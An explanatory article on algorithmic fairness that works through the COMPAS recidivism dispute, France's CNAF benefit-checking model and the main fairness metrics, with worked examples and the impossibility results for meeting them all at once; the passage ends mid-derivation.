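# Can Bias Mitigation Make Algorithms Neutral or Just? Fairness Metrics and Their Limits

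## What is claimed when an algorithm is called unbiased?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated scoring systems treat different groups of people, and what their builders can do when the treatment differs. Welfare agencies use such systems to choose which households to inspect, employers to screen job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. The disputes mostly concern protected groups, which are defined by a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers debated numerical tests of fairness in the years around the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but had largely dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s. Interest revived in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk almost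 twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its tool was fair.

Organisations that score people now often describe their systems as unbiased, or say they have removed the bias. They can mean quite different things by this.

### Neutral, fair, just

People who call an algorithm unbiased may be claiming that its results are neutral, fair or just. A result is neutral if it came only from data and arithmetic, with no value judgement. It is fair, in a limited sense, if it passes a stated numerical test comparing groups, called a fairness metric. It is just if it gives people what they are owed.

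Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed a risk tool for US bail hearings called the Public Safety Assessment, aimed to give judges "reliable and neutral" information, Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported. The US government's "Unbiased AI Principles" call for political neutrality in the language models that federal agencies buy. In France, the national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores households by how likely their benefits are to contain errors. When its ethics committee discussed the groups that appear unusually often among the high scores, officials replied that "over-representation" was a statistical finding and not a value judgement, according to CNAF's published minutes, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). That is correct about the counting, but the count depends on the score, and somebody at CNAF had to decide what the score would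 predict.

A fairness claim is easier to check when the speaker names the metric. IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without naming one. The software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, filed a complaint in December 2024 and later finalised an order against the company. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint but declined to treat equal error rates as the meaning of "unbiased". He wrote that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, their diligence in training the system, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world. He supported the complaint on the narrower ground that a company that leaves the word undefined must be able to back up every reasonable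 reading of it, including equal error rates.

Many other companies have been as vague as IntelliVision. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 firms selling algorithmic tests of job applicants. Fifteen mentioned bias in some form. Only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact (a gap between groups' selection rates), and three named the US four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the most selected group's. The terms also shift in meaning. The National Institute of Corrections' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Can Produce Race-Neutral Results* (2017) uses "race-neutral" while arguing that risk tools can reduce disparate impact on people of color. That is a claim about outcomes, and it leaves open whose values went into the tool.

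CNAF uses the language of justice in its publicity. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the fund's algorithm as a way to secure "paiement au juste droit", payment of the rightful amount. By this CNAF means the amount that legislation provides, paid at the right time. Giving people what they are legally entitled to is good, but a household could receive every euro the law allows and still have a complaint about the law, or about how often inspectors visit.

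### From data to decision

CNAF has published its model's inputs, weights and source code, which makes its system convenient to follow from start to finish. The fund's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month, based largely on what those households declare, and the rules are complicated enough that people make mistakes.

The builders began by choosing a label, the recorded outcome that a model is meant to predict and that they test it against. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the label here as an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. Staff had checked a random sample of 12,000 files from across the caseload and found such an overpayment in 18 per cent. If they had picked files on suspicion instead, the model would have learned mainly about people whom inspectors already suspected. CNAF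 said it chose overpayments over underpayments because 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 10 per cent of underpayments. That is a sensible reason, though a quarter of the money that checks put right in 2024 was money the fund owed to claimants.

The inputs are the facts about each household that the model may use. The version for periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations has 17 inputs, including income relative to the minimum wage, the benefits a household receives and recent changes in its file. A simpler version for the period since has 11.

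Logistic regression, a standard technique, turns the inputs into a score, which is the model's estimate for a person or household. It works on odds, which are the probability that a household has the outcome divided by the probability that it does not. Each input multiplies the odds by a fixed number, its odds ratio. A household with odds of 0.2, for example, has a probability of about 17 per cent. Receiving more than €250 a month of the activity bonus, a top-up for people on low pay, has an odds ratio of 2.7 compared with receiving none. This raises the household's odds to 0.54 and its probability to 35 per cent. If instead a guardianship body manages the household's file, the odds ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls to about 6 per cent.

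A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the organisation flags or selects a person. CNAF has no fixed threshold. Its inspectors work through a list in descending order of score, though they may depart from it, for instance to plan a sensible round of home visits. In practice, the number of files they can check determines the threshold. According to CNAF's minutes of an ethics working group, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the great majority of checks are on files with scores in the top 5 per cent, and inspectors reach nearly every file in the top 1 per cent.

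The final step is acting on the scores, which in 2024 led to 166,000 checks. A third were in person, and 7 per cent ended in a finding of fraud. Members of the ethics committee suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments. The same scores could also have led to offers of help with the form, which a household that objects to an inspection might welcome. Whether a high score is a burden therefore depends on how it is used, which the model does not determine.

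### Why leaving out race or sex does not remove it

A common defence is that the system is never given the protected characteristic. Workday's *Trust by Design* says the company's widely used recruiting tools are neither designed to identify race, age, disability or gender nor trained on them. CNAF likewise left out sex, nationality and address. Some benefit rules differ for foreign nationals and can lead to overpayments, so in dropping nationality the fund knowingly gave up information that might have helped prediction.

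Some permitted inputs, called proxies, carry the same information as the protected characteristic. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls deleting the characteristic naive for this reason. Plaintiffs suing Workday argue, in part, that its software could infer disability from employment gaps and a history of medical leave (CXM, 2026). An employer who deletes the disability column but keeps the one for employment gaps keeps much of the same information. The court rejected a procedural objection and let the disability claim proceed, but that ruling did not decide whether the software makes such inferences. Workday calls the claims false and says that, as of January 2026, the court had made no substantive findings against it and had dismissed all claims of intentional discrimination.

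The model used by France's CNAF has no input for single parenthood. The closest input is the work status of the claimant and any partner, and 98 per cent of single-parent families fall into its reference category, which does not change the score. Yet single-parent families make up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores in the version for earlier periods, and 40 per cent in the newer one. CNAF attributes this to some benefits being more error-prone than others, and to families whose circumstances combine several complications.

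Developers can also remove proxies or limit their influence. Raghavan and colleagues found that two hiring vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, removed inputs that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic, or gave them less weight, as part of what they call debiasing. But several inputs that each reveal little about a person's group may reveal a lot together, and an input such as income can be both a proxy and a legitimate basis for a decision. CNAF concedes that its model uses economic situation, one of the 26 grounds on which French law restricts discrimination, but says this is unavoidable because so many benefits depend on income. Twenty-five organisations are asking France's highest administrative court for a ban, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, which argues in its court filing that the new model's inputs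 still discriminate directly.

Matching totals do not rule out proxies either, because one input can raise a group's scores while another lowers them by the same amount. Ferrara proposes a check in which the auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, group information is shaping the scores.

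### Counting the errors

Comparing how a tool treats different groups requires counting its mistakes in each. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people each for some outcome. In group A, 500 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 400 of them, along with 100 people who do not. In group B, 200 people have the outcome, and the tool flags 160 of them, along with 40 people who do not.

Group A alone is enough to show the basic measures. Its members fall into four cells:

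| Group A | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 400 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool correctly flags, 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent are the tool's false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags, 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent.

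Precision and the true positive rate are equal here only because the tool flags as many people as have the outcome. If it flagged another 100 people who do not have the outcome, the true positive rate would stay at 80 per cent, but the false positive rate would double to 40 per cent and precision would fall to 400 out of 600, about 67 per cent. Someone who has declared everything correctly has most reason to worry about the false positive rate. A manager paying for inspections will look first at precision, and CNAF plans to track a version of it by comparing its model's hits with those of a random draw. A random draw has a precision equal to the base rate, so the model needs a precision above 18 per cent on the fund's own sample to do better than random selection.

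### Statistical bias and unfair disparity

"Bias" can refer to two different problems, and either can occur without the other. In statistics, bias is error that consistently skews an estimate in one direction and does not average out as cases accumulate. In public argument, the word usually means an unfair difference in how groups fare.

The hypothetical tool flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, a group of the same size. These totals exactly match the number of people in each group who have the outcome, but a member of group A is two and a half times as likely to be flagged. Whether that is unfair depends on things the counts don't show, such as what a flag leads to and why the outcome is more common in group A.

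If instead 200 people in each group had the outcome and the tool flagged 300 in each, with the same mix of correct and mistaken flags, it would overstate the outcome by half in both groups while treating them identically. Closing a gap can even introduce statistical bias. If the operator forced the original tool to flag 350 people in each group, the difference in flagging would vanish, but the tool would understate the outcome by 150 people in group A and overstate it by 150 in group B. Lost accuracy has become a separate regulatory concern. In July 2026 the FTC, with Ferguson now its chairman, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, as Moriarty (2026) noted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

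Professional standards and law assess bias differently. The American Psychological Association's principles for selection tests, as Raghavan and colleagues describe them, focus on "predictive bias", where a test systematically over- or under-predicts for a particular group, and reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. The four-fifths rule starts with unequal outcomes, which the employer can then justify. In the 2019 sample, every hiring vendor's concrete claims about debiasing concerned outcomes, so a buyer who took "unbiased" to mean "equally accurate for everyone" would have misread them.

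Single parents in the French data fit neither pattern neatly. In CNAF's figures, 31 per cent of single-parent families have a long overpayment, against 18 per cent of all households, and they account for 27 per cent of such overpayments. This implies that they are about 16 per cent of households, yet they fill at least 40 per cent of the top scores. The top of any ranking gathers people with several risk factors at once, so the jump from 27 to 40 is not in itself evidence of statistical bias. A test for bias would compare single parents with other households that have the same score, to see what share of each group turns out to have an overpayment. If the share is lower among single parents, the score exaggerates their risk. Even if the shares match, and the score is therefore accurate about single parents, CNAF still has to defend sending so many of its inspectors to one kind of family.

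## How do the mathematical definitions of fairness differ?

In 2016 two organisations tested COMPAS for racial bias on the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions. One compared people who had the same outcome, while the other compared people who had the same score. The case of the French single parents also requires comparing people with the same score. The organisations' disagreement prompted much of the later research on how to define fairness.

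### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked whether they reoffended. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

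Among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and that its scales were equally accurate for both. The company measured what share of people with a given score went on to reoffend. COMPAS looks much better on this test. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of those who were Black and 59 per cent of those who were white reoffended. Those figures are in ProPublica's own tables, calculated from the same counts as the error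 rates.

That September, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that COMPAS's recidivism scales were built for people on probation or parole, while the reporters had studied people awaiting trial. But Broward County mainly used the scores before trial, so this objection applies more to the county's practice than to the reporters' findings. The criminologists also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the ratio between them increased.

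The reporters had also found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Flores and colleagues thought it odd to explain a score by arrests that came after it. The reporters replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they were checking whether race was related to the score after accounting for other differences, not forecasting anything. That check seems reasonable, though it largely repeats the error-rate comparison with more controls.

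Two of the reporters' other arguments were weaker. They inferred that the score worked differently by race from a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, in a sample of over 10,000 people. They also answered the complaint about base rates with a measure that does not depend on them. By this measure, a medium or high score multiplies a white defendant's odds of reoffending by 2.23 and a Black defendant's by only 1.61. This is correct, but ProPublica took it to mean that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own tables show that the Black defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend.

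Both sides missed a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people they could not follow for two years, unless those people had reoffended. This wrongly kept 998 reoffenders in the sample and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. With the error corrected, 55 per cent of Black defendants and 49 per cent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. The false positive rates did not change, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

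Error rates did differ between the two groups, and scores did mean roughly the same thing for both. The main disagreement was over which of these facts shows whether a tool is biased. Flores and colleagues used professional testing standards to check for predictive bias. The reporters thought it mattered more that, among people who did not reoffend, the chance of getting a high-risk score differed by group.

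### Demographic parity

In the formulas that follow, P(flagged | group A) means the probability that the tool flags a person, given that the person belongs to group A. Demographic parity requires that the tool flag the same share of each group:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

Demographic parity reflects the moral idea that a benefit or burden should fall on groups in proportion to their size. It appeals most to people who think that the groups would have had the same base rate in a fairer society, or that a workforce or student body ought to resemble the population. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The four-fifths rule is a looser version that allows a limited gap between groups.

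The tool in the two-group example flags 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it fails demographic parity. If being flagged led to a benefit, such as a job interview, group B's impact ratio would be 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's warning threshold of 0.8.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two criticisms of demographic parity. First, it doesn't restrict which members of each group get flagged. An operator could satisfy it by using the tool on group A and picking 500 people at random from group B. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without malice, when a developer has little data on one group and the model's choices within that group are almost random. Second, a tool that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, because it would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B.

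### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed a different test, which they called equalized odds. It requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to:

P(flagged | has the outcome, group A) = P(flagged | has the outcome, group B)

P(flagged | does not have it, group A) = P(flagged | does not have it, group B)

The first line equalises true positive rates and the second equalises false positive rates. COMPAS failed this standard in ProPublica's analysis. The moral idea is that nobody should be more likely to be wrongly flagged, or to escape a flag they deserve, because of their group. A perfect tool always passes, since it makes no errors in either group.

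The proposal is also meant to change developers' incentives. When a lender's model works well for the majority but badly for a minority, it is normally the minority that is harmed, for instance when the lender turns down people who would have repaid. If error rates must be equal, the lender cannot use its more accurate predictions for the majority until its predictions for the minority are just as accurate, so it has a reason to collect better data.

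Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version of equalized odds, called equal opportunity, which requires only that true positive rates be equal across groups. The positive outcome is one that counts in a person's favour, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group, but the lender's error rate for people who would default may differ between groups.

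The two-group tool satisfies this weaker demand because it flags 80 per cent of the people with the outcome in both groups. It fails the full demand because its false positive rate is 20 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, so people without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in group A. How reassuring the equal true positive rates are depends on what the tool predicts. If it predicts benefit fraud, fraudsters in both groups are equally likely to be caught, but the weaker demand leaves out the requirement for equal false positive rates, which protects honest claimants.

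### Equal precision and calibration

Equal precision, or predictive parity, reverses the question. It starts with the people the tool flagged and asks how many have the outcome:

P(has the outcome | flagged, group A) = P(has the outcome | flagged, group B)

The rationale for equal precision is that a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone. If flags were less reliable for one group, an inspector who treated all flagged people alike would burden members of that group on weaker evidence. The two-group tool has equal precision, at 80 per cent in each group. COMPAS comes close, and Chouldechova found that it satisfies equal precision when the cut-off for "high risk" is set at 4 or above.

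Equal precision applies to one threshold at a time and concerns only the people above it. Calibration within groups applies to every score. It requires that, in each group, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome:

P(has the outcome | score s, group A) = P(has the outcome | score s, group B) = s

If a tool gives 100 people in each group a score of 0.7, about 70 in each group should have the outcome. A judge or an inspector can then read the score in the same way for everyone. Chouldechova uses a weaker definition, without the final "= s", which requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in both groups. This definition is easier to apply to COMPAS, where a score of 7 was never meant to indicate a 70 per cent chance.

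A tool can be calibrated and still fail equal precision. Suppose everyone the two-group tool flags has a score of 0.7 or 0.9, and the scores are calibrated, so 70 per cent of the people at 0.7 and 90 per cent of those at 0.9 have the outcome in each group. If each group's flagged people are split evenly between the two scores, precision is 80 per cent in both groups. If instead 150 of group B's 200 flagged people are at 0.7 and 50 are at 0.9, then 105 plus 45 of them have the outcome, and group B's precision falls to 75 per cent. The tool now fails equal precision, although its scores are still calibrated, because the mix of scores above the threshold differs between the groups.

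The opposite can also happen. If 80 out of 100 people in group B had the outcome at each of the two scores, precision would still be 80 per cent. But a score of 0.7 would understate their risk and a score of 0.9 would overstate it, which someone who checked only the flags would not notice.

Flores and colleagues tested the COMPAS scores and found no significant difference by race in how they related to rearrest. The rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29 and 35 per cent at low risk, 53 and 56 at medium, and 73 and 75 at high. The scores were much less well calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of women. A judge who read a high score the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Calibrating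 the scores by sex would have required the county to take a protected characteristic into account.

### One tool, different verdicts

The table puts the two-group example beside COMPAS, using ProPublica's original counts and treating a medium or high score as a flag.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 59% | 35% |
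| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 63% | 59% |
| Share of unflagged people with the outcome | 20% | 5% | 35% | 29% |

The two-group tool has equal true positive rates and equal precision across the groups, but it fails demographic parity and has unequal false positive rates. Its maker and its critics could therefore each cite accurate results to support their case. More careful engineering would not remove every conflict between the definitions, because no imperfect tool can satisfy certain combinations of them when the groups' base rates differ.

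The last row shows another gap that equal precision does not capture. Among people the tool clears, a fifth in group A have the outcome, compared with a twentieth in group B. Some researchers therefore require more than equal precision. Under the condition that Ferrara calls sufficiency, a person's group must add no information about the outcome once we know the tool's prediction. This must hold both for people the tool clears and for people it flags, so the two-group tool does not meet the condition.

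All of these tests need at most three facts about each person: their group, their outcome, and their score or flag. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they do not take into account what the inputs mean or how the model uses them. This makes them practical for outsiders, who often cannot inspect how a commercial tool works. But the same paper shows that two situations can produce identical results on every such test even when they have different causes and many people would judge them differently. Two other definitions try to account for more than group totals, but they require information that is much harder to get.

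### Individual fairness

A tool can treat groups equally on average and still treat some individuals badly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) worried that a firm could satisfy demographic parity by filling its minority quota with badly chosen people, perhaps to make the rest of the group look unsuitable. They proposed instead that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, an idea that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency.

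To make this exact, they need a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand. Call it d(x, y), running from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. The system, M, gives each person a probability of each possible result, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The rule is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose an employer considers two applicants to be 0.1 apart. If one has a 70 per cent chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent. The rule uses probabilities so that chances change gradually between similar applicants. With a fixed cut-off, the applicant just above the line would be certain to get an interview and the one just below certain not to, a difference of 1 between two people who may be almost identical.

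Treating everyone alike satisfies the rule but is usually useless, so the method selects the system that best serves the organisation's purposes while obeying the rule for every pair of people. One of the paper's examples is a credit card company that reportedly used a tracking network to sort visitors to its website into 66 groups and choose which cards to show them. Under the rule, the company could still pursue the customers it wanted without steering similar visitors towards very different offers.

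The main objection is that somebody has to decide who is similar to whom. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with a year's experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. How different they are depends on the job, and probably on whom one asks. The measure of similarity can also reintroduce discrimination. If an employer counts gaps in employment as a large difference, the rule will allow the employer to treat an applicant who took medical leave very differently from one who did not.

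Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They argue that lenders and universities already rely on such measures, usually without saying so, and that these would be better in the open. A regulator could impose a measure, or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and the public could debate and revise it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that, because scoring every pair of people is difficult in practice, a panel of experts could score a small sample of pairs. No sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee that developers can prove.

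These replies address the workload better than they address the disagreement. A panel can save an employer from comparing every applicant with every other, but its members may differ about what a master's degree is worth, and the formula does not resolve such disagreements. However, Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to come from outside the organisation that makes the decisions.

### Counterfactual fairness

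Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(g) = y | x, g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | x, g)

Here g is the person's actual group and x is everything else we observe about them. Ŷ(g) is the prediction for the person as they are, and Ŷ(g′) is the prediction the model would have made had they belonged to group g′. For every value y, the two predictions must be equally likely to equal y.

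Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe what influences what. It usually includes background factors that nobody observes directly. The analyst estimates the person's background factors from what is known about the person, changes the group in the equations, and then recalculates everything the group affects, including the prediction.

The paper's simplest example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose that a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 2, the one in the group has a liking of 3 and the one outside it has a liking of 2. Leaving race out of the model makes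 the insurer's prices unfair, because an insurer that knows only how much each driver likes red cars will charge the driver in the group more, though both are equally likely to crash. If the insurer also knows their race, it can subtract the 1 and charge them the same.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the protected characteristic does not influence, but in practice there may be few of these. When they predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 law students, they believed that race and sex had influenced both the entrance exam scores and the earlier grades. They therefore assumed a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex, estimated it for each student, and predicted from that. The typical error was about 6 per cent higher than with a model that used everything. They assumed that their own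 causal model was true when they checked the ordinary models for counterfactual fairness, so the exercise illustrates the method but does not show that the causal model was right about law students.

Under counterfactual fairness, we imagine that a person's race were different, along with anything that race influences, perhaps including their schooling, neighbourhood and income. This is less strange than imagining a change in race alone, but someone who had been of a different race from birth might have had such a different life that it is unclear in what sense they would be the same applicant. Some people conclude that race and sex cannot be causes at all, because nobody could change them and watch what happens.

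Kusner and colleagues call that conclusion counterproductive. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if making all of them together is not. For example, researchers already change the race an employer perceives by randomly assigning names to job applications. This is a good answer when the complaint is about how an employer reacts to an applicant. It helps less with the law students, because the model has to estimate how race affected someone's grades over many years, and no experiment comes close to reproducing that.

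The causal model is also hard to check. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments cannot generally show which set is correct. They describe such models as provisional and suggest that when several are plausible, a developer can look for predictions that are approximately fair under all of them.

Some of the choices are moral. The paper discusses a textbook case from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, rejected a higher share of women than of men. In the paper's version, sex affects admission only through the course people apply for, and women were rejected more often because they chose more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues find this acceptable if the choice was under the applicants' control, and they offer a variant of their definition that lets a developer declare some causal routes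 fair. Someone who thought that schools had steered girls towards certain subjects could accept the same causal model and still call the result unfair.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) replies that the causal approach makes explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. Two people who disagree about Berkeley's admissions can at least find out that they disagree about how freely women chose their courses, which the admission rates would not show them.

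## Why can the definitions not all be met at once?

A tool's false positive rate, true positive rate and precision are all calculated from the same four counts of people, so for a group with a given base rate, any two of them determine the third. If two groups have different base rates and are equal on two of these measures, they will generally differ on the third. Within a year of the COMPAS dispute, researchers had proved conflicts of this kind both for tools that flag people and for tools that score them.

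### The equation behind the error table

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool's correct and mistaken flags are:

true positives = true positive rate × p × N

false positives = false positive rate × (1 − p) × N

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives the equation that Chouldechova published:

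false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The first bracket is the odds of the outcome in the group. In the two-group example, group A has odds of 1, so the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Group B has odds of 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. These results match the false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent in the original counts.

Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the odds. Both the odds and the false positive rate are four times as high in group A. Moving the threshold does not remove the disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which the error rates differ at every threshold.

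The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Even with equal precision and equal true positive rates, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for them. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants.

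The three measures can match across groups even when the base rates differ and the tool is imperfect. A tool that flags half the people with the outcome in each group, and nobody else, has a precision of 100 per cent, a false positive rate of zero and a true positive rate of 50 per cent in both groups. Summaries of the impossibility result are therefore slightly too strong when they say, as they often do, that the measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect. The summary becomes correct if people cleared by the tool must also be equally likely to have the outcome in each group.

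### Repairing the two-group tool

Suppose the operator of the two-group tool requires equal error rates. Without better information, the operator cannot cut group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and still catch 80 per cent of the people with the outcome. But the operator can equalize the rates by making decisions about group B worse. This means keeping the tool's result for a random 80 per cent of group B and, regardless of the tool's result, flagging another 16 per cent and clearing the remaining 4 per cent.

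Among people in group B without the outcome, the operator now flags 5 per cent of the 80 per cent, plus all of the 16 per cent, which makes 20 per cent. Among those with the outcome, it flags 80 per cent of the 80 per cent, plus the 16 per cent, which makes 80 per cent. On average, the results are:

| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 400 | 160 | 160 |
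| Flagged, without the outcome | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 32% |

Both error rates now match, but half of the flags in group B are mistaken. Nobody in group A is better off, and another 120 people in group B are wrongly flagged. If a flag means a home inspection, the repair does not seem to have helped anyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises a similar objection about pretrial detention. Making the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate can, in some circumstances, lower their false positive rate to parity. But judges then detain Black defendants by chance rather than because they pose the highest risk.

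A better repair might do less damage, but it could not restore equal precision. The odds of the outcome are four times as high in group A as in group B, so whenever the error rates are equal, the odds that a flag is correct are also four times as high in group A. After this repair, those odds are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give people scores. They considered three requirements: the score must be calibrated within each group, and the average score must be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. The last two requirements extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

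The proof starts with calibration, which means that if 100 people have a score of 0.7, 70 of them have the outcome. The 100 scores also add up to 70. The same is true at every other score, so a whole group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, and the group's average score equals its base rate, p.

Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome, and x the average score of people without it. A share p of the group has the outcome, so the group's average score is also py + (1 − p)x. Both expressions describe the same average:

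p = py + (1 − p)x

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

Under the other two requirements, x and y must be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50 per cent, the last line becomes 1 − y = x. With a base rate of 20 per cent, it becomes 1 − y = 4x. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool must predict perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone without it.

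The other exception is when both groups have the same base rate. Both groups then produce the same equation, which many values of x and y satisfy. The simplest solution gives everybody the base rate as their score. This meets all three requirements but is useless because it does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a more informative solution may or may not exist.

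We can see the conflict by turning the two-group tool's flags into calibrated scores. Flagged people in both groups get 0.8, since 80 per cent of them have the outcome. Unflagged people get 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. People with the outcome then have similar average scores, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B. But people without the outcome average 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B, a more than threefold difference, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

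The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome and little else. It holds however the scores are produced, and whether or not the person producing them knows which group someone belongs to, so it applies to human judges too. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example in which more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect way of estimating a person's risk will then be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give one sex higher average estimates among either healthy people or carriers. Returning bail decisions from an algorithm to judges would not remove the conflict, though it might hide it, since judges rarely write down probabilities.

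### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so these groups must have different average scores.

The conflict with equal error rates takes one more step. The share of a group that the tool flags is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate. If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives:

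gap in share flagged = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

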